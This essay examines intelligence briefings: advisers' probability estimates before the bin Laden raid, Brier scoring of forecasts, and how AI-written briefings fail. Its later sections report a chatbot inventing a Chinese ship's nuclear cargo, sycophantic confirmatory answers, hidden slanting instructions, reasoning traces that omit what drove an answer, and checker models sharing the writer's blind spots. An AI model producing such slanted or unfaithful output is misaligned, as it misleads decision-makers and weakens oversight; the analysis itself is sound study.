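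One of his examples shows what can happen without such a system. Only the US Army, and mainly its branch that specialised in biological weapons, really wanted to keep them. But neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change, so the question never reached the president. President Nixon's staff then introduced formal studies that set out the options, which contributed to his decision to renounce the weapons.

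George wanted a "custodian" to manage the debate fairly. In *Comment*, a reply published the same year, Destler (1972) objected that George had defined this role carefully but said little about how the custodian would get enough influence to do the job. Much of that influence would have to come from the president's confidence, so the system depends on a president who wants to hear the debate.

A more basic objection is that rival advice lets leaders pick the answer they already prefer. Destler quotes a related point from Theodore Sorensen, a former adviser to President Kennedy. A president who chooses between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake.

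This objection is more serious for intelligence than for policy. George was mainly concerned with arguments about what to do, in which a president's preferences properly count, but those preferences have no bearing on whether Northland is about to attack. A president who adopts the more pleasant of two reports has learned nothing, and can now cite a document in support. Withholding the second report would not solve this, because a leader can ignore a single report too. It would help if the president said before reading the two reports what evidence would change the decision, and afterwards gave a written reason for rejecting either view.

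The evidence for multiple advocacy is mildly favourable. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a later review by George and Eric Stern, found that such practices had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them unevenly, which made them hard to evaluate. George was reviewing his own idea, and the laboratory evidence he had cited in 1972 was only partly relevant. In one study, 58 simulated budget committees of business students decided by majority or unanimous vote. Nobody tested the White House's arrangement, in which one person listens to the argument and then decides.

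### Who was in the compound?

In 2010 the CIA followed a man it believed to be Osama bin Laden's former courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A tall man walked around inside the walls but never left. He might have been bin Laden, but the evidence also fit another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. By December the CIA's team was 60% confident that he was bin Laden, according to Time's *How It Went Down*, and about 40 intelligence reviews examined the question over nine months.

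*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts of what President Obama heard in the spring of 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA's team put the chance at 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people seemed to put it at about 80%, though some went as low as 40% or even 30%.

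Obama also asked for a late check of the CIA's case. Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a red team review it and reported in the last week of April. Admiral William McRaven, who was planning the raid, recalled in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that Leiter gave a range of 40% to 60%. McRaven thought the mission was off when he heard the lower figure. In Bob Woodward's account, quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go After Bin* (2011), Leiter said about 40% and added that this was 38% better than anything they had had before. The journalist Mark Bowden told WFSU (2012) that some of those who red-teamed the CIA's findings went as low as 20%.

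These accounts differ partly because the meetings left almost no written record. To preserve secrecy, the White House circulated no written agendas, and participants could not brief their own staff afterwards. McRaven and Nicholas Rasmussen, then a White House official, acknowledged that they might misremember some details. Writing down each estimate would have been a security risk, but it would have let Obama, and later anyone else, compare the estimates properly.

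Morell thought the advisers disagreed because of their past experience, not because they had seen different intelligence. His own experience included the CIA's work on Iraqi weapons. According to Bowden, Morell said the evidence for those weapons had been much stronger than the evidence in this case.

Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about even. In Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, which draws on new oral histories, Robert Gates, the defense secretary, remembers him calling it a "50/50 crapshoot". A week after the raid, Obama described it on television as a "55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014). Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, described the raid as a 51–49 call, according to Obama's memoir as quoted in Ahmad's *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad* (2020), but she meant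 how narrowly she favoured going ahead, not the chance that bin Laden was there.

The debate about what to do was much closer to George's ideal. On 28 April Obama asked everyone for a view, including the officials in the back row, and he did not announce a decision in the room. Vice President Joe Biden opposed the raid. Gates also had doubts. Michèle Flournoy, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Lessons From History Series* that she and a colleague went over the risks with him again and changed his mind. Obama ordered the raid the next morning. American commandos found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

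### Averaging, choosing one and starting again

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have combined the estimates logically. They imagine two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80. If you cannot tell which urn you are drawing from, your chance of getting a red marble is 60%, halfway between the two. Likewise, someone who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the chance were 60%. If the higher figure seems twice as believable, the combined estimate is (80 + 80 + 40) ÷ 3, or about 67%.

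Applied to four of the figures that Obama heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%), different responses give very different answers:

| Response | Chance that bin Laden is there | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average all four | 69% | All four are equally credible |
| Average all but the lowest | 78% | The red team's figure deserves no weight |
| Choose the team leader's | 95% | The other three add nothing |
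| Choose the red team's | 40% | The other three add nothing |
| Discard all four and say "50-50" | 50% | None of the estimates is informative |

Relying on one adviser can be right if that person has a much better record, but it ignores what the others know. Discarding all four estimates ignores even more, including the fact that three of the four advisers thought bin Laden was probably there. If Obama had weighted the other three estimates equally, he would have had to give the lowest one about 74% of the weight to reach 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he was leaning towards caution, or following a common habit of calling complicated questions 50-50. They would have given the red team less weight than the others because it had instructions to be sceptical.

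In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay argues that Obama's remark meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. Kay is probably right about what Obama meant. But a president's decision to order or cancel a raid still implies a judgement about whether the target is likely enough to be there. If Obama was willing to go at anything above 40%, it made no difference whether he believed 50% or 69%. If he had needed 60%, treating it as a coin flip would have led him to cancel a raid that his advisers' combined judgement supported.

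Averaging also requires that the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Their average is 35%, but neither knows what the other learned, and the two clues together should push the estimate above 40%. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. So the president should first ask whether the analysts have read each other's evidence, and average their figures only if they have.

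Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts weigh one another's credibility and give the president one combined figure. Analysts are better placed to do this than a president who hardly knows them. But a single figure such as 69% would hide the disagreement that the formats for dissent are meant to reveal, and it would give great influence to whoever sets the weights. It seems better to present the combined figure first, followed by the range of estimates and the main reason they differ.

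They also want analysts to say how far an estimate might move if the leader waits. Suppose the chance that bin Laden is at a suspected site is now 70%. In one case, the sources have little more to offer, and in a month the estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 35% chance of proving that he is there, a 15% chance of proving that he is not, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The average is 70% in both cases, but the leader has a much better reason to wait in the second.

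The actual situation in April 2011 seems to have been closer to the first. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, said the agency had probably learned all it could in the near term. The helicopters needed dark nights and cool air, and McRaven thought missing the first half of May would delay the raid by about four months, during which the secret might leak. Obama could not have learned any of this from a label such as "moderate confidence."

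### "A fair chance"

Describing probabilities in words can also mislead leaders. In 1961 President Kennedy was considering a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), General David Gray, who wrote the Chiefs' report, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and he resented not having been warned more clearly.

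Under Directive 203, Gray would have had to write "unlikely", which is an improvement. But the directive's terms still cover wide ranges. "Likely" runs from 55% to 80%, which includes both Morell's estimate and that of most people in the room. Friedman and Zeckhauser mainly object to the bottom of such scales, where a word such as "remote" might mean one in ten or one in a million, a difference that would matter to a president judging the risk of a nuclear attack.

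Officials often resist numbers because they fear that leaders will mistake a guess for science and act rashly on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by giving national security professionals hypothetical decisions, some with the odds in numbers and others with the odds in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants made their own estimates, using numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among the least accurate. So numbers seem to help people who read briefings, but those who write them may need training before they use numbers.

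Statements of confidence influence readers too. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* distinguishes three meanings of "confidence": how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the answer. In an experiment with national security professionals, each affected their decisions differently. If a briefing gives only "moderate confidence", the reader has to guess which meaning the writer intended.

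These surveys asked about imaginary cases, and nobody's career depended on the answers. *Value of Precision* examined nearly 890,000 numerical forecasts from the tournaments described below and found that rounding them to match the agencies' standard terms consistently made them less accurate.

### Scoring two analysts

The raid found bin Laden, but this does not prove 95% was the best estimate, because events with a 40% chance happen quite often. To learn whose judgement to trust, a leader needs many forecasts and a way to score them.

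The usual method is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is each probability and *o* is each outcome. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

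| Event | Happened? | Analyst A | A's squared error | Analyst B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland attacks this autumn | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Northland renews a trade agreement | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Northland's president leaves office by June | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.08** | | **0.215** |

B did better on two of the three events but has a much worse score, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily. That penalty is usually right for a leader, since confident mistakes can start wars.

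The score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. An analyst who believes something has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by saying 100%. This helps answer the objection that analysts will exaggerate to pull an average their way, because although they still can, doing so will damage their record.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone. Suppose each of a series of independent events really has an 80% chance. One analyst always says 80%, which is perfect calibration, and the other always says 60%. After three events, the worse forecaster has the better score 49% of the time. After 30 events this falls to about 6%. A president who trusts an adviser for being right about one famous case is relying on very little. (An AI system could make 30 forecasts in minutes, though the outcomes would take just as long to arrive.)

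### What Canada found

The clearest evidence about working analysts comes from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports that 15 of the secretariat's Middle East and Africa analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions gave a probability for most forecasts, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Two experts from outside the division recorded the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

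The 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94% of them were on the correct side of even odds. A Brier score depends partly on how predictable the events are, so the researchers split it into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first figure is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate of the forecast events as the probability. The second is how much the analysts improved on that score by distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The third is the penalty for imperfect calibration, which was small. The analysts' forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

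The analysts were also too cautious. The best simple correction turned their 75% forecasts into 90% and their 25% forecasts into 10%. They were most cautious on questions that were harder or mattered more to policy. This is understandable, but it doesn't help the reader. Experience helped a little. When one event happened and another did not, senior analysts had rated the first as more likely about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

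Some of the forecasts were easy, such as one that neither of two countries was likely to launch an offensive war within six months, since most countries don't launch one in that time. Tetlock's experts answered different questions, so the comparison with them is loose. But a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words and found similar accuracy and caution. The reports' key judgements did as well as the other forecasts, which is evidence against the idea that the analysts scored well mainly by padding their reports with easy questions.

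The Canadian unit removed the numbers from its reports before sending them out. Its managers could find out how accurate the analysts were, but the ministers and officials who relied on the analysts saw only the words.

### The forecasting tournaments

The American agencies tried a more open approach. By 2010 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), had set up secret prediction markets in which intelligence employees could bet on future events, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. From 2011 to 2015 it also ran public tournaments. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how IARPA paid five university teams to forecast hundreds of outcomes of the sort analysts deal with, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea, and ranked the teams by Brier score. The winner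 was the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers from around the world.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. People who forecast well at first generally continued to do so. Luck alone would not have produced this consistency, so a long record helps a leader decide whom to believe. The better forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and they revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons also improved forecasts.

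The participants were volunteers without access to secrets, and the organisers chose questions that would have clear answers. The results still make a strong case for agencies to score their own analysts, but Mandel and Barnes wrote in 2014 that agencies seldom did so. Analysts rarely used numbers, nobody routinely recorded what happened, and some officials may have feared the results. None of Directive 203's nine standards requires anyone to check later whether a forecast came true, so a leader who wants to know an agency's record should ask for it.

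### What a score leaves out

Moynihan wanted to judge Team B and its opponents by how well each had predicted events, which the Brier score measures. But the Canadian researchers could apply it to only 39% of the 3,881 judgements they began with. A quarter explained past or current events, often by giving a cause, and 15% were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Many of the remaining forecasts were too vague to score.

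Judgements about motives, such as Team B's about Soviet aims, are among the most important that can't be scored, because they never get a plain yes-or-no answer. An analyst can at least turn a claim about motives into forecasts of behaviour that can be scored.

Scoring also works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose Northland attacks in one autumn out of 20. An analyst who said 1% every year would have a Brier score of 0.049, and one who said 5%, the true rate, would score 0.0475. The scores are almost identical, although the first analyst thought attacks were five times rarer than they are. Someone who forecast every month that Hamas would not invade Israel would have had an excellent record until October 2023.

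A successful warning can lower an analyst's standing. Suppose the analyst gives an 80% chance of attack, the president telephones Northland's leader, and the brigades go home. The forecast then incurs a penalty of 0.64. Writing "80% if we do nothing" would be fairer, but the president's call would make that forecast impossible to score.

Finally, a score covers only the questions somebody asked. An agency that chooses its own questions can improve its average by forecasting that peaceful countries will stay at peace. The president can prevent this by supplying some of the questions, but has to think of them first.

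## How AI-written briefings are produced and how they go wrong

The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored wrote their own reports, but an analyst today can leave much of that work to an AI system. A briefing is AI-written when such a system has done most of the selecting, interpreting or wording, even if a person's name is at the top.

American intelligence agencies were using AI for parts of this work by 2024. Thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies had access to a CIA system called Osiris, according to Fortune (2024). It wrote annotated summaries of unclassified material and answered follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but inclined to make things up.

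### What the CIA is handing over

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Neither account gives the report's subject or its readers, so it could have been anything from a summary of foreign newspapers to a judgement about a war.

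Ellis was more specific about what comes next. Within about two years, the CIA plans to build AI "co-workers" into all the platforms on which its analysts work. He said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports his assurance that people will still make the important decisions. The tasks he listed are less modest than that sounds:

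| Task for the AI | What people still do | What could get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming material and flag trends | Review what the AI flags | A report that the AI did not flag |
| Draft key judgements | Accept, change or reject the draft | A frame that the analyst would not have chosen |
| Edit for clarity | Approve the text | A lost "we judge" or "probably" |
| Compare drafts with tradecraft standards | Decide what to do about the faults it finds | A draft that follows every rule and is wrong |

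The entries in the last column are possibilities, and human staff have produced all of them. But drafting key judgements is hard to separate from thinking. An analyst who starts with a finished paragraph has to notice what is missing, which is harder than deciding what to include. Key judgements were also the only part of the Iraq estimate that many people read.

Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner". The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

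*AI and Expertise*, an article by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot attend another country's cabinet meetings, so somebody else has to find out what happened there and what it means. AI adds a second delegation, because the president relies on an analyst who has relied on an AI system. An analyst who has not read the original reports is in much the same position as the president.

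### Reports to Congress in five hours

The Pentagon is already using AI to write for readers outside the department. The law required it to send Congress about 500 reports in 2000 and 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described loading the relevant papers into an AI system and getting in five hours a draft that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

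If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 140 people full time. At five hours each, they would occupy fewer than four. Some of the 200 hours presumably went on formatting and chasing signatures, which can be cut without harm. But some went on reading the underlying papers and arguing about what they meant, and whoever signs the five-hour version may not have done either.

There is little evidence on the quality of AI-written briefings. Another Pentagon official, Jacob Glassman, asked a short-staffed team to write a report with GenAI.mil, the department's own AI tool. A week later the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. That may be true, but the people judging the report had just been spared the work of writing it themselves. Rogelberg notes that it is still unclear whether the output is any good.

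Michael also thinks these reports are repetitive and that only a handful of people read them, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*. If so, few people would notice a mistake. Congress uses the reports to oversee the Pentagon, and it now depends on text that the Pentagon's AI wrote from papers the Pentagon selected. The department has always chosen what to tell Congress, but a staff officer who spent 200 hours on a report could answer questions about it afterwards.

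Adoption is still uneven. The number of Pentagon personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, or about 43% of the workforce. But Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that anyone looking for a revolution in white-collar work "wouldn't know it at the Pentagon". These can both be true because someone who uses a chatbot once to tidy up an email counts as a user.

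### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

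*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's findings on how the error occurred. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI to write up this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which went out.

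The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Most people know to be a little careful with an answer they can see came from a chatbot. Once the same claim appeared in the usual briefing format, readers had reason to assume that somebody had weighed the sources. Similarly, analysts first treated Iraq's tanker trucks as a possible sign of chemical weapons, then used that interpretation as a premise for the next assessment. One sentence in the AI-written briefing would have helped: "An AI system inferred the cargo from a manifest and intercepts, and nobody has checked its inference."

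News organisations that summarised CNN's story disagree about who found the error. Schuler credits officials who examined the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, but then describes the chatbot as one "used by the analyst". Taken literally, this means the analyst discovered the origin of their own report, so Schuler's version is more plausible. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, not the chatbot. This partly depends on how you assign blame, because the chatbot produced the error and the analyst passed it on.

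CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear from the accounts why officials looked again. If the military always re-examines the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late, but if one person just happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

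One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". This is one anonymous person's guess about how China would have reacted, but boarding a Chinese ship over imaginary nuclear parts would have been serious even if it hadn't led to war. Senior people ask to see the evidence for an armed boarding, but they don't notice a false sentence about a ship's cargo in a weekly summary, which can stay in the files until another analyst or chatbot uses it. CNN's sources described different parts of the government using different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output.

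### Invented facts and agreeable answers

Human staffs also pass on false information, as when analysts believed Curveball's invented account of mobile laboratories. But an analyst who made up a ship's cargo would know it was made up and could expect to be fired. An AI system can produce a false detail without anyone intending to deceive, and in the same fluent prose as the true ones. The reader then gets none of the usual clues, such as an awkward pause when someone asks for the source.

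Models make far fewer errors than they did when Mulchandani compared them to a drunk friend, but each remaining error can be harder to catch, because someone who has checked 50 correct answers is unlikely to check the next one carefully. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research, published in January, in which people using AI spent less and less time scrutinising its answers, a pattern the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

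AI systems also tend to give answers that fit the views of the person asking. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with an AI's help. Some used an ordinary chatbot, while others received examples drawn without regard to what they already believed. The second group discovered the rule about five times as often. The ordinary chatbot had effects similar to "providing people with confirmatory evidence" (quoted in Washington Technology), making people more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth.

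The same thing could plausibly happen in intelligence analysis, although it is very different from a number puzzle. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that Northland's exercise conceals an attack, and asks an AI system for signs that Northland is preparing one. The system reports the field hospital, which is four times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and the cancelled leave, which is, say, twice as likely. The odds go from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19, or about 30%. The system does not mention the lack of ammunition orders, because the analyst did not ask for signs of peace. That lack is only a third as likely before an attack as during an exercise. Including it would have brought the figure down to about 12%, so the answer badly misleads the analyst even though every fact in it is true.

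Human subordinates also tell leaders what they want to hear, usually because their jobs depend on it. An AI system doesn't have that motive, but it tends to agree with anyone who asks it a question, including junior analysts, whom human colleagues have little reason to flatter. A briefing can therefore become slanted when an analyst first queries the system, long before a president's preferences affect it.

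### Instructions the reader never sees

Whoever sets up an AI system can give it standing instructions that apply to every answer and that users normally do not see. Most are harmless, such as a rule to use Directive 203's terms for likelihood. But suppose the instructions include this one:

> Describe Northland's autumn troop movements as an exercise unless there is confirmed evidence of hostile intent.

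This rule could be a sensible guard against false alarms, or it could have been added because the president has just signed a treaty. Either way, the question is decided before any analyst has looked at the evidence, and a reader of the briefing would not know the rule existed.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested how much hidden instructions of this kind can influence people. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to answer as a left-wing partisan, a right-wing partisan or a neutral citizen. In one task, people gave their views on little-known political topics. In another, they played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and could revise the division after discussing it with the chatbot.

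People who talked to a slanted chatbot moved towards its side in both tasks, even when that side was the opposite of their own. The conversations averaged only about five messages. Those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. The effect on an experienced official would probably be smaller, because the money was imaginary and people have weak opinions on topics they have barely heard of. But a president may not have firm opinions about a distant country's army either, and reads such briefings every day for years.

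A leader who wants human analysts to slant their work has to pressure many people, some of whom will complain, resign or talk to a reporter. Changing an AI system's instructions could slant the briefings in every office overnight without anyone being dismissed. But the instructions would be written down, unlike a spoken hint to an analyst, so an inspector could read them if someone had kept a copy and the inspector knew to ask for it.

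The companies that build the models also shape their answers, through training and instructions. Defense One reported that Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several suppliers so that no one firm's "whims" can limit its work. He was apparently thinking of limits on how the agency may use a model, since the Pentagon had recently fallen out over such limits with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The same argument for using several suppliers applies to a company's influence on the content of assessments.

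### One model in many offices

Suppose three offices examine the ship's manifest separately, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three misread it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three ask the same model the same question, the chance could be close to one in ten. In both cases, the president would see three offices in agreement.

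Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the differences between people that let someone notice what a shared model misses. They provide no measurements, but the Iraq case suggests why those differences matter. Human agencies shared a false assumption there too, but the Energy and State departments dissented on parts of it because their analysts had different training and had read the evidence for themselves. If every department had started from the same AI draft, they might not have dissented.

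Volume makes this worse. Suppose a group of AI agents writes 200 short reports a day, and a person needs an hour to check one against its sources. Checking them all would take 25 people working eight-hour days. An agency with five checkers can check a fifth of the reports properly or glance at all of them, and glancing at all of them will look better in the statistics. Edmondson warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* (*Studies in Intelligence*) that platforms that reward speed and easy reading gradually make restraint harder to sustain, and that this pressure rarely causes an immediate error. An agency may therefore use AI writers for a year or two without obvious problems before it discovers that it has stopped making some checks.

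It may also run short of people who can check briefings. Junior analysts learn to judge evidence partly by writing bad drafts and having a senior colleague criticize them in detail. They will be the reviewers in ten years, so if an AI system writes the drafts, they will still need to get that training another way.

### Reasons given afterwards

A leader who doubts a briefing can ask an adviser for reasons, as George H. W. Bush did before the Moscow coup. An AI system will also give a clear, well-organised answer when asked for its reasons, but that answer may not describe what produced the conclusion.

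In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer. They slipped hints about the answer into test questions and looked for cases in which a model used the hint. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for an answer that really came from the hint. That model is now old, and the figure will differ for current ones, but a reader who has only the explanation cannot tell whether it is accurate.

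People don't always explain their reasoning accurately either. Some of the British analysts who tried ACH reached conclusions their own matrices did not support, and people also invent respectable reasons for what they already believe. But a leader who has worked with a briefer for a year has some sense of when that person is bluffing, and the briefer knows the leader will remember a bad explanation. Asking an AI system to explain its explanation mostly produces more text of the same kind.

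### What AI writers do better

The strongest argument for AI writers is that they can read everything. The two people who prepared the President's Daily Brief in 1970 had a morning to get through the overnight cables, and inevitably skimmed. An AI system could read all of them in the original languages, along with every earlier report on the subject. The analysts who wrote the Iraq estimate in 2002 were also short of time, and people do dull work badly when they are in a hurry. A system with access to the files could have listed every report on Iraq's mobile laboratories and traced each to its origin, which would have led again and again to Curveball.

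AI is also good at applying the same rule every time. It can check whether each judgement in a draft has a source, whether the summary is more confident than the body, and whether "likely" means the same thing on page 2 as on page 40. A human reviewer can do all this but gets tired. Analysts rarely have time to write down the alternatives they considered and rejected, but an article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can now record each of those steps. Readers could then search a log of the analysis as well as read the finished document. This would improve on most current reports, provided the log records what happened and somebody reads it.

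In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, also in *Studies in Intelligence*, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it unless they change how they work. The worry is reasonable. A White House aide who can get a fluent answer from a commercial chatbot in ten seconds will not always wait for the courier at six the next morning. If the agencies refuse to use AI, their readers may turn to AI tools that have no access to the secret evidence.

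Finally, an AI system has no career or security clearance to protect, and nobody can frighten it by dismissing the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council. In one small example, reported in Futurism's *Strike One*, a user of the Pentagon's own chatbot said it had called an order to kill two survivors of a strike "unambiguously illegal", and a military source told reporters of getting a similar answer. A junior officer might have hesitated to write that to a superior.

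But the company that supplies the system does have something to lose. After Anthropic declined to relax its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the defense secretary designated its products a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Other suppliers will have noticed, and one that wants to keep its contracts could adjust a model that keeps giving officials unwelcome answers. The analysts who use the model might never learn of the change.

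## Applying the older remedies to AI-written briefings

President Ford's advisers waited about a year for Team B to start, and the team then took about twelve weeks to write its report. A second AI model can reassess a briefing in minutes, so an agency could commission a rival assessment of everything it produces. AI also makes the other remedies easier to carry out. But each remedy depends on something AI may take away, such as a critic who makes different mistakes from the writer, or a reader who can open the original files.

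### A rival model as Team B

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 briefings, 100 of which contain a serious error, and a second model checks them all. If the second model misses 20% of the errors, 20 flawed briefings go undetected. If its errors are correlated with the first system's, meaning that both tend to be wrong about the same things, it might miss 60% and leave 60 undetected.

| | No checker | Checker with different blind spots | Checker with the writer's blind spots |
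|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors that reach the reader | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Briefings that pass | 1,000 | 920 | 960 |
| Share of passed briefings with a serious error | 10% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

These figures assume that the checker never rejects a sound briefing. The president sees only how many briefings pass, so a checker that misses more flawed briefings makes the writer look better.

A second checker with exactly the same blind spots as the first would catch none of the errors that remain.

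### How alike are the models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them.

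One pair of models from different companies had no publicly stated link, yet gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. One may have been built on the other, and a buyer looking for a second opinion would have had no way to know.

A model that judges another model's work tends to approve wrong answers it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave inflated ratings to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

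Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement overstates how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 94%, *k* is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A *k* of 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models would, and a *k* of 1 means they are always right or wrong together. The researchers' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each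 answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

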